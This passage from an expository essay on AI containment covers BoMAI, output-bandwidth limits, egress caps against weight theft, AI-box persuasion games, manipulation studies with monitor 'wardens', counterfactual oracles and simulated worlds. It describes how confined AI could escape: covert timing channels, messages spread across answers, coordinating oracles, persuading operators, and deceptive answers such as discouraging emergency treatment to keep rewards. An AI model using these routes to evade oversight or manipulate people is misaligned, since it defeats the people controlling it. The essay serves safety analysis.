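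Their solution is to make BoMAI sceptical of such beliefs from the start. It considers many world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards, and it plans with the most probable one. Each program has unlimited memory for working out what happens between episodes, but only ℓ cells of memory for working out what happens during one. Its initial probability includes the factor

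β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.01, ten extra memory cells make this factor 10^20 times smaller. A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode is over. If its rewards depend on outside events, it has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), extends the penalty to a program's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding one memory cell.

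### What the theorem establishes

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their main theorem is that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof shows that the world-model BoMAI chooses becomes accurate with enough experience. It also shows that, with a small enough β, BoMAI will probably stop choosing models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. If every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, only benign models are left. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would.

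These results depend on several assumptions:

- The real world is among the worlds that BoMAI considers, and the mentor's real behaviour is among the behaviours it considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one.
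- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI.
- No information leaves the room until the episode is over.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each of ten standard simulated control tasks. Tasks with more variables tended to need larger networks. A pendulum with three variables needed a layer of 8 units, and a two-legged walker with 24 variables needed 1,600. But an easier version of the same walker, also with 24 variables, needed only 400, so difficulty matters as well as the number of variables. Testing the assumption would require comparing one world with a larger world that contains it, and they found no existing data on that.

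One design for keeping information in the room uses a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives. The designers thought a nation or a large company could easily afford it.

### Objections to BoMAI

The theorem does not cover the period before BoMAI's world-model becomes benign, or give the length of that period. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe during this period anyway, because it would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

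The early draft did not have the memory penalty and used other mechanisms, which involved forgetting, to guard against false beliefs about the stored reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a result about the long run needed those mechanisms. If BoMAI acted on a false belief about its stored reward, the outcome would be evidence against the belief, so it could do this only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof in which the agent did not have to try something dangerous first. That is a better guarantee, though it still applies only after some unknown episode.

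This reliance on experience also makes BoMAI unsuitable for Armstrong's resets. Operators who returned it to its initial state after every episode would keep it in the early period that the theorem doesn't cover. They could restore a later saved state instead, but they would have no way of knowing whether it was late enough for the theorem to apply.

Other objections concern what happens inside the room. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could. He also imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether the symptoms need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the rewards would stop. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can reward without leaving. He had called the agent "benign" but changed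 this to "unambitious", the property he had formally shown.

Christiano's main complaint was that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Anyone who relied on it would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues reply that a deceptive answer isn't catastrophic if the agent has no goals outside the room, so its operators can experiment until the answers improve, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. The 2021 paper also suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. Their reply assumes that the operators don't act on a harmful answer before they discover that it is wrong.

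BoMAI has no aims beyond the current episode because its algorithm directly maximises that episode's reward. This is hard to reproduce in practice, because developers can't write aims directly into a language model's weights. They can limit the rewards used in training to single episodes, but the trained model may still end up with other aims. Cohen thought that practical approximations of BoMAI might break its guarantee in a related way, by containing "optimization daemons", parts of a learned system that pursue their own aims.

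### What forgetting costs

Resets can be useful even to operators who aren't worried about escape. Armstrong pointed out that if an AI got tired or lost motivation, its owners could save it at its best and reload that state whenever its work got worse. But an agent that spends weeks on a large program needs to remember which repairs it has tried and why people rejected them. If it forgets after each session, it will repeat work and mistakes, or somebody will have to explain everything to it again.

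Companies have responded by giving their products more memory. In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models keep files from one session to the next. These products save text outside the model and put some of it into the context of later runs. An agent may therefore start in a newly restored sandbox with information from the previous run.

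Saved notes are easier to control than knowledge in the weights because operators can read and delete them. But a mistaken or malicious note can affect every later run that loads it. These products also remember users' preferences and habits to be more helpful, and that information is similar to the knowledge about researchers that Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep an AI from accumulating. One compromise is to delete the notes when each task ends. An agent could then finish a long job without accumulating knowledge about the people it works for across many jobs, although it could still learn a lot about them during a task that lasts weeks.

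A wipe can also destroy evidence. If an agent tampers with a test and the operators immediately restore the snapshot, they lose the files it changed and the programs it left running. Investigators then have only the logs and transcripts stored elsewhere. BoMAI's box would leave them even less, since a breach would end with an erased memory and an explosion. The Guillotine hypervisor's third isolation level is better for investigators because it leaves the model's memory intact.

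Operators of an ordinary virtual machine can do something similar by saving a copy of its final state before restoring the starting state. They have to keep that copy out of the AI's reach, because it contains everything the reset was meant to remove.

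## How much safety does a narrow output channel buy?

Resetting an AI does not take back an answer someone has already read, but operators can also limit how much the AI sends out. This is one of the few containment measures whose strength they can quantify.

### Measuring a channel

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is enough to report the result of a coin toss. If an AI has to choose its answer from a fixed list of n options, the answer carries at most

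log2(n) bits.

An answer chosen from a list of n options carries at most log2(n) bits. For eight options, the limit is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A series of k such answers can take n^k forms, so it carries at most k × log2(n) bits.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less on average if the reader can partly predict it. If the reader is already 80 per cent sure of a "yes", the average is 0.72 bits. Containment calculations should use the maximum, because an AI that wants to send a message need not give the expected answers. They should also include everything else the reader can observe. For example, if the AI can choose how long to take over an answer, the delay is a covert channel, and leaving it out makes the total too low.

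In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. A thousand answers carry at most about 1,585 bits, enough for 198 characters of ordinary computer text at one byte each.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, note that language models can compress Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. If the sender and the reader had the same model, those 198 bytes might hold nearly 2,000 characters. Even so, the oracle's channel is very narrow by current standards. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests, a large model's replies to competition mathematics problems averaged 1,083 tokens.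 A reply of that length can carry up to about 18,000 bits, eleven times as much as a thousand answers from Armstrong's oracle.

Armstrong thought that limiting an oracle to three possible answers would considerably increase the time it needs to manipulate its users. More questions, or more detailed answers such as a probability to three significant figures, would give it more opportunities. There are 900 such probabilities between 0.100 and 0.999 alone, so one answer could carry almost 10 bits, about as much as six three-way answers. He added that the extra detail may save some follow-up questions. Measured in bits, the detailed answer is the better choice if it replaces more than six three-way questions.

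### What the limit does not cover

The number of bits in an answer does not show how much depends on it. "Is this drug safe?" and "Will it rain tomorrow?" both have one-bit answers, but a false answer to the first could kill people. The people who ask decide what to do with each answer, and therefore how much harm a wrong one can do. A narrow channel is better at blocking output nobody asked for, such as a long argument or a computer program, because these take many bits.

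Armstrong and O'Rourke build their low-bandwidth oracle around this idea. Its operators list the allowed answers, none of which should lead to the oracle's release. For more general questions, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, so a careful team would have to guess low.

Suppose the team trusts no message longer than 5 bits, but its question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. It could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half would be on the list of safe answers, but the two together might form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the team can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second. The best questions are therefore those people can divide into small parts and check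 one at a time.

A single oracle could cause the same problem by spreading a message over several answers. The design therefore requires an oracle that optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. Wiping its memory between questions would not be enough, because the readers remember the earlier answers and can combine them.

Some questions also give the oracle too much influence over events. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the list has N companies and the oracle's choice finishes in place r, its reward is

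(N − r) / (N − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. But if investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, it can make almost any choice come true. A question suits this design if the best answer remains the best after people have heard it.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy set out a scale of communication with a confined AI, from unrestricted conversation to none. He recommended a level in between, at which people ask only "safe questions" and the AI picks from a restricted set of answers. A safe question is one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence.

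His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. The scientist asks an AI which to try first. If exactly one works, finding it by choosing at random takes either three or six years, with an average of four and a half. A correct answer therefore saves a year and a half on average. With a false answer, finding the cure takes six years, but that could also have happened by chance without the AI.

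A group of experts would check each question before anyone asked it. Only simple programs with no power to release the AI would handle the exchange. Yampolskiy believed the protocol would be secure against leaks even if the AI had a full description of it.

The argument from luck works best for a single question. Twenty such questions have about a million (2^20) possible combinations of answers. Chance could have produced any of them, but an AI that answers all twenty can pick the combination it prefers. The experts would have to consider where a whole series of answers might lead, which is much harder than checking that both answers to each question are acceptable.

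Babcock and colleagues describe a version in which a program securely shuffles the yes-or-no answers before releasing them, which destroys any message that depends on their order. Ten answers in a known order can form 1,024 patterns, or ten bits. If the reader sees them unlabeled and in random order, only the number of yeses is left, which is at most about 3.5 bits. But the reader then can't tell which answer belongs to which question. If the program restores the labels so that people can use the answers, it also restores all ten bits.

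### Are a few bits worth having?

One objection is that an AI this restricted is hardly worth building. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would fall behind if they used such heavy containment. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* describe a limit of a few multiple-choice questions as the "strictest possible policy" and list it among the expensive strategies.

Yampolskiy's definition limits the AI's usefulness further, because if people could find every answer themselves, the AI can only save them time. After a run of good answers, users will also want to ask harder questions, and each small relaxation of the restriction will seem reasonable.

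Even a short answer can be very useful. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an oracle that reveals only whether a given program ever stops running, and asks which program would give civilisation the most useful information. A mathematician could write a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and stops only if it finds one. The oracle's one-bit answer would then reveal whether the conjecture was true.

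The mathematician would have to trust that bit, because a single bit can't contain a proof. Aaronson also imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can check. People wouldn't have to trust this genie, but pointing to evidence usually takes more than one bit. A very narrow channel is therefore most useful when people can check the answer themselves, as the cancer researcher can by testing the cure.

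For cases where success is hard to judge, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest having an oracle pick the most promising research project from a list. The operators fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. With 1,000 projects on the list, the oracle's answer contains about 10 bits and could direct a large budget, but the operators have to pay for a second project to find out whether the advice was good.

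Rinberg and colleagues measured how much ten bits from a stronger AI can help a weaker one. They used two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its work. To find out how much Opus had contributed, the researchers repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions. They also had Opus write the questions. The table shows the percentage of problems that Haiku corrected, counting only those that it had first got wrong and that Opus could solve.

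| Test | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

According to the paper's summary, ten questions recover 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between Haiku and Opus on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Much of this gain came from having Haiku recheck its work. The 72 per cent comes from a set of only 12 number theory problems, on which Haiku reached 67 per cent by answering its own questions. In 31 per cent of all successful corrections, Opus had answered yes to every question.

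Going from 10 questions to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. Haiku often failed to ask about the step that was wrong, which limited how much extra answers could help. Better questions helped more on the programming and expert tests. But if the large model is the one in the box, its questions are output too, and they take up far more than ten bits. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, so the experiment shows what ten reliable bits can do but doesn't account for the large model's own mistakes.

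### Limits on data leaving a data centre

Companies that sell access to language models can't restrict them to yes-or-no answers, but they can use the same arithmetic to protect the weights, because a large model's weights take up far more space than any one answer. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Engineers call outgoing data egress, and a limit on it an egress cap.

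Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the data centre can send out 10 gigabytes a day. Removing all the weights would take

1,000 / 10 = 100 days.

The output cap works even if no one spots the theft at the start or knows who is behind it, whether that is a criminal group or a model trying to copy itself. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it does little to contain an agent's actions, since a harmful command may be only a few bytes long.

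Serving many ordinary customers requires a much higher cap. If each customer receives 5,000 words a day (about 30 kilobytes), a daily cap of 10 gigabytes is enough for about 330,000 people. A service with 100 million customers would have to send 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the model, and images and video would require much more. A cap high enough for that traffic can't protect the weights by itself, so the operators also have to check that the outgoing data consists of answers to customers.

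A thief also may not need to move a full terabyte. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that compressing weights 16 to 100 times could shorten a theft from months to days. The 100 days in the example above would fall to about six days with 16 times compression, or to one day with 100 times. The evidence is firmer for 16 times, though it comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

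A shorter theft is also less likely to be noticed in time. If the operators have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for 100 days is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. Over six and a quarter days, the chance is 73 per cent. Most of the protection in this example comes from the extra time the cap gives the operators to notice the theft, and they lose that protection if nobody is watching.

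Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues found that a language model compressed chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size after extra training on the right subject, and to 18 per cent without it. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so operators could compress the answers and lower the cap on daily output. If they lowered the cap from 10 gigabytes to 1, a thief would need about two months to remove a model compressed sixteenfold.

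This form of compression gives likely text short codes and unlikely text long ones, so ordinary answers use less of the allowance than strange ones. But the receiving computer has to run the same model and get exactly the same probabilities. Hardware differences can change the probabilities slightly, and even a small mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has put a cap of this kind into practice. On 22 May 2025, it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3, which included limits on outbound traffic to make it harder to steal the model's complete weights (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

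In its report on these protections, Anthropic describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. It calls them more experimental than most of the 100 or more security controls it added at the time. Security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. The company expected its limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

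Outsiders can't repeat the 100-day calculation for Claude without knowing the cap and the size of the weights, and Anthropic's description doesn't give a figure for the cap. Anthropic designed the protections as a whole to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders. It excluded nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, who might be patient enough for a slow theft.

Before it could limit outgoing data, Anthropic had to find out what was leaving its systems and why. It reports that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, a benefit that did not depend on the size of the cap. It also wrote that the caps were a step towards keeping model weights on air-gapped networks, which it might eventually have to do.

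In a 2026 study, Rinberg and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic, propose stricter output caps for more capable models. The most capable model would send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker one, which would write the full reply to the customer. Customers would get some benefit from the stronger model while very little data left the machines holding its weights. The proposal depends on the weaker model being safe enough for a looser cap. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer may not help if every model good enough to write useful replies is itself extremely dangerous.

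## Can an AI get out through the people who use its answers?

Output limits control how much an AI can tell people, but not what those people do next. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

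A year for such a prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters, so the prisoner can plan each message at length. But if a master takes one minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years to learn whether the last message worked. Vinge regarded speed alone as a weak form of superhuman ability, and a mind that also thought better might need less feedback.

An AI's answers could lead people to free it in two ways. The AI might persuade an operator to release it, or people might unintentionally free it by adopting something useful that it designed. Most experiments so far concern persuasion.

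### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, played two games against people who doubted that any AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI and each opponent played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out, even though he had promised one $10 and the other $20 for keeping him in.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may lie but can't offer real money or make real threats, and only a voluntary release counts. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree,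 because Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted. He later played three more games, after people offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and won one, which brought his total to three releases in five games.

A single release refutes the claim that a person firmly resolved not to release an AI never will. The games are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be consistent with any underlying rate between about 15 and 95 per cent. In fact they were volunteers, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

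The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a human and that giving in would cost them only some money. A real operator would have far stronger reasons to refuse, but a real AI could have months instead of hours to persuade them, and might be much more persuasive than any human player.

Later games have the same problems. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours, with no money at stake and no public announcement beforehand. Some readers replied that they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported because everyone expects them. Another suspected that gatekeepers give in so that people will take AI risk more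 seriously. Without transcripts, outsiders can't rule this out. One reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the conversation and report only whether the gatekeeper had such a motive.

### Measuring persuasion

Controlled studies avoid most of these weaknesses, although they test something milder than a release. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was better than people paid to be persuasive at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. Quiz takers complied less often once they had seen that the model was unreliable, but that helps only when people can soon tell that the advice was bad.

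*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with experts and reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the humans were elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

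The AI lost this advantage when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so the limit only brought the AI down to the level of a skilled human. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This fading does little to help containment, since an operator who regrets releasing an AI may not be able to undo the release.

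Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

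The test most like an operator's decision about access is a small study, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 120 people made four decisions with the help of an AI, which had a hidden goal in half of the cases. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to all of the participant's personal files. Across the four scenarios, participants without any protection made the choice the AI wanted 65.4 per cent of the time.

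None of these participants had training as an operator, an explicit rule to follow or a job to lose. Signing the petitions took almost no effort, and refusing to share files would not have conflicted with anything the participants were supposed to do. We therefore can't estimate from these studies how likely a trained operator would be to release an AI. If the pattern in the petition experiments carries over, the operators most likely to give way are those who already think the AI should have more access. Containment can fail if one of them gives way once, even if the average operator would not.

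### Answers that people act on

Yudkowsky's rules don't count an AI escaping through advice that people use. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint has not lost the game, even if a real AI could obviously use it to get loose. Outside the game, this situation is more ordinary than a gatekeeper agreeing to release the AI. People ask for code, designs and plans because they intend to use them, so the AI could escape without anyone breaking a rule.

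Suppose a hospital asks a confined AI for a program that schedules its operating theatres. The staff read the program, test it on last year's records and install it on the hospital's network. The AI's program now runs outside the box with the hospital's permission. It could do harm under conditions that the tests didn't cover, even if the virtual machine, the memory reset and the output limit all worked. The staff might never find out whether the harm was deliberate or a mistake.

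The danger depends on how well people can check an answer before they rely on it. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the two prime factors of a large number. A new drug takes years of trials to check, and the only full test of a ten-year plan for an economy is to carry it out. Yampolskiy's "safe questions" largely avoid this problem, because people could answer them without the AI.

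### Why reviewing is harder than counting

A simple program can enforce a length limit without understanding the AI's answer, but a reviewer has to work out what will happen if people believe the answer or use it. The reviewer's task gets harder as the AI becomes more capable, while the limit stays the same. Reviewers also have to read the answer, which exposes them to any persuasion it contains.

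People are poor at noticing false statements in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and their team checked the factual claims that persuaders made and asked their listeners whether the persuader had "lied or made things up". The listeners' answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A professional reviewer with time, reference material and test equipment should do better than someone in a short chat, but would also face harder material than arguments about public policy.

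Looking for manipulative language isn't a reliable way to detect manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden persuasive goals in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained cues such as appeals to fear or guilt when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. A filter that removed every obvious appeal to fear might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect.

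### Adding people, samples and second opinions

An obvious precaution is to require several operators to agree. If an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading any given operator, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading three is one in a thousand. But operators who read the same message may fall for the same argument, and one who is convinced may help to convince the others. The arrangement also has to make release technically impossible without all of them. If any one of ten operators can open the box alone, the chance that at least one does so is

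1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent.

Yudkowsky suggested games with committees of gatekeepers, but his standard rules allow only one, so his results don't measure how much a committee helps. Extra operators add little protection against a harmful program that looks harmless, unless at least one of them has the skill to find the fault.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a different kind of second opinion. Another AI, which they call a warden, followed the conversation and privately warned the participant when it detected manipulation, but could not block anything. With the warden, the manipulative assistant achieved its hidden goal 30.4 per cent of the time instead of 65.4 per cent, even though the warden was a weaker model than the assistant. The warden also caused some excess caution, and honest assistants succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often. More than halving the success rate of manipulation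 is valuable in everyday use, but a 30 per cent success rate is far too high if a single success releases a dangerous system.

Operators who can't check every answer could check a random sample. If they examine a fraction q of the answers, and k of the answers are harmful, the chance that they examine at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q at 5 per cent, that chance is 92 per cent for 50 harmful answers but only 5 per cent for a single one. If the checkers recognise just one harmful answer in five, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 drops to about 39 per cent. Sampling can therefore expose an AI that keeps giving harmful answers, but it is poor at stopping one decisive answer unless the fear of discovery deters the AI. Operators also have to hold answers back until the check is complete, or they may discover the harm after it has happened.

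Armstrong proposed catching lies by comparing the answers of separate oracles, which works best for questions with one right answer. Two honest oracles may write different scheduling programs, so a difference between the programs isn't proof of a lie. Agreement is also weak evidence of honesty if both systems learned from similar data and share the same blind spots. The oracles might also coordinate without exchanging messages. One commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of Armstrong's designs, points out that an oracle could treat its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles have chosen. If it gives a manipulative answer, others like it probably have as well, and one of those answers may already have started the process of releasing it.

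### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle values release above everything else and that at least one answer it could give would lead to its release. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of permitted answers. It would still choose an answer that led to its release if the list contained one, so its safety depends on people having left all such answers out. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give any answer but gains nothing from a manipulative one.

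Suppose an investor asks a counterfactual oracle what a company's profit will be in three months. The procedure has four steps:

1. The oracle writes down a prediction, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the prediction permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens only occasionally.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the investor read the prediction.
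4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automated system waits three months, looks up the profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The investor reads an answer only when the oracle has already received a reward of zero, so manipulating the investor gains the oracle nothing. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best to answer every question as though nobody will read it.

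The reward also has to favour honest estimates. Let F be the actual profit and o the oracle's prediction. One suitable reward after an erasure is −(F − o)², which gets worse as the error grows. Its expected value is

−(variance of F) − (expected F − o)²,

where both the variance and the expected profit refer to a world in which nobody reads the prediction. The oracle can't change the variance, so its best choice is to set o equal to the expected profit.

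*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the chain of causes. In its diagram, what happens in the actual world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens there.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, they reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 if the prediction was erased earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only in cases where the prediction was erased. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would have had to predict 10.5, the only prediction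 that would match the resulting profit. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when its predictions are public, but its reward does not depend on how people react to them.

### What the counterfactual oracle assumes

The argument works only if the oracle cannot influence the random process or deceive the automated system, and cares only about its reward in the current episode. As with BoMAI, developers can't be sure that training will produce a system with no other aims. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle which ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

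When an answer is erased, people also have to leave the question unanswered. If the investor asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's prediction can account for someone reading the second's answer, so it no longer describes a world without oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid such repeats, but Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want every answer and ask again in different words.

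Competing companies could break the rule without meaning to. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips. Each prediction leaves out the oracle's own influence but accounts for people reading the other oracle's prediction. The two oracles may then arrive at a price that comes true because both predicted it, which the design was supposed to prevent. Avoiding this would require the companies to cooperate, or an oracle that predicts a world in which oracles are impossible, and nobody knows how to train one.

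Even if all the assumptions hold, the oracle learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure, 500 training examples require about 50,000 questions, some of which take months to resolve. In *Contest*, a post offering prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong acknowledged that users would have to give up long discussions and free choice of questions. He also warned that an answer about a world where nobody reads it might not mean much in a world where someone does.

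The design works better for forecasts than for the code and plans that people find hardest to check. An automated system can compare a predicted profit with the published one. To score the hospital's scheduling program, the system would have to run it on simulated operating lists, which might let the program interfere with its own score. If the scoring were secure, the oracle would gain nothing by hiding something harmful in the program, but the oracle would also have no reason to avoid a harm that the simulation didn't measure.

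## Can an AI be kept from learning about the world outside?

An AI has to know something about its operators to manipulate them. Operators can try to withhold that knowledge by controlling the AI's evidence about the outside world. They can restrict its input, which leaves gaps in its picture of the world, or put it in a simulated world, which gives it a different picture.

### A world with its own physics

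In 2010, Chalmers proposed that developers create the first human-level and smarter AI systems in simulated worlds, rather than in robots that share space and resources with people. Each AI would be free to do as it liked in its simulated world, and researchers would observe its behavior there before giving it any access to the real world.

Chalmers considered two ways of building such a world. A full simulation, which includes the physics of the AI's own brain, would need enormous computing power. The other way needs less, because it gives the world simple physics and runs the AI's mind as a separate program, as video games do with their characters. The inhabitants could then examine their world and their own bodies without finding their brains. Chalmers expected them to conclude, like Descartes, that mind and matter are separate. They would also find it hard to reach and improve their own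 code, which makes the design safer.

He called a truly leakproof world impossible or pointless because an AI is useful only if people observe it, and observing it lets information out. People also control whether the AI is released, so an AI that could talk to them might offer to cure diseases in return for its release. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human books could work out how its observers think and then behave in whatever way would lead them to release it.

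Chalmers concluded that operators have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not talk to the AI, and should remove any quirks that suggest somebody designed its world. He doubted that this would contain a superintelligence, which might find clues its designers had missed or plan around the possibility that it had designers. But he thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could safely study less advanced systems. If those systems behaved well, the operators could allow them limited communication, and later give them robot bodies and access to their own code. If they behaved badly, the operators could leave them isolated or slow the simulation down. Chalmers thought switching the simulation off might not be an option, because killing conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide.

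Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, developed a similar idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He proposed raising agents from scratch in closed simulations of historical or fantasy worlds without computers. The agents would learn from their surroundings and each other, and would never read anything from our world. Developers would compare designs by how well the agents treated one another.

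Chalmers wanted to know whether a particular AI was safe to release, whereas Cannell wanted to know which design reliably produces considerate agents. Cannell's question fits how people would use the results. An agent raised in a simulated medieval village wouldn't know enough to be useful to a software company, so the company would have to train a new agent of the same design on knowledge of our world. The simulation can't show whether the new agent would be equally considerate once it knew about computers, money and the people who built it.

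### False levels of reality

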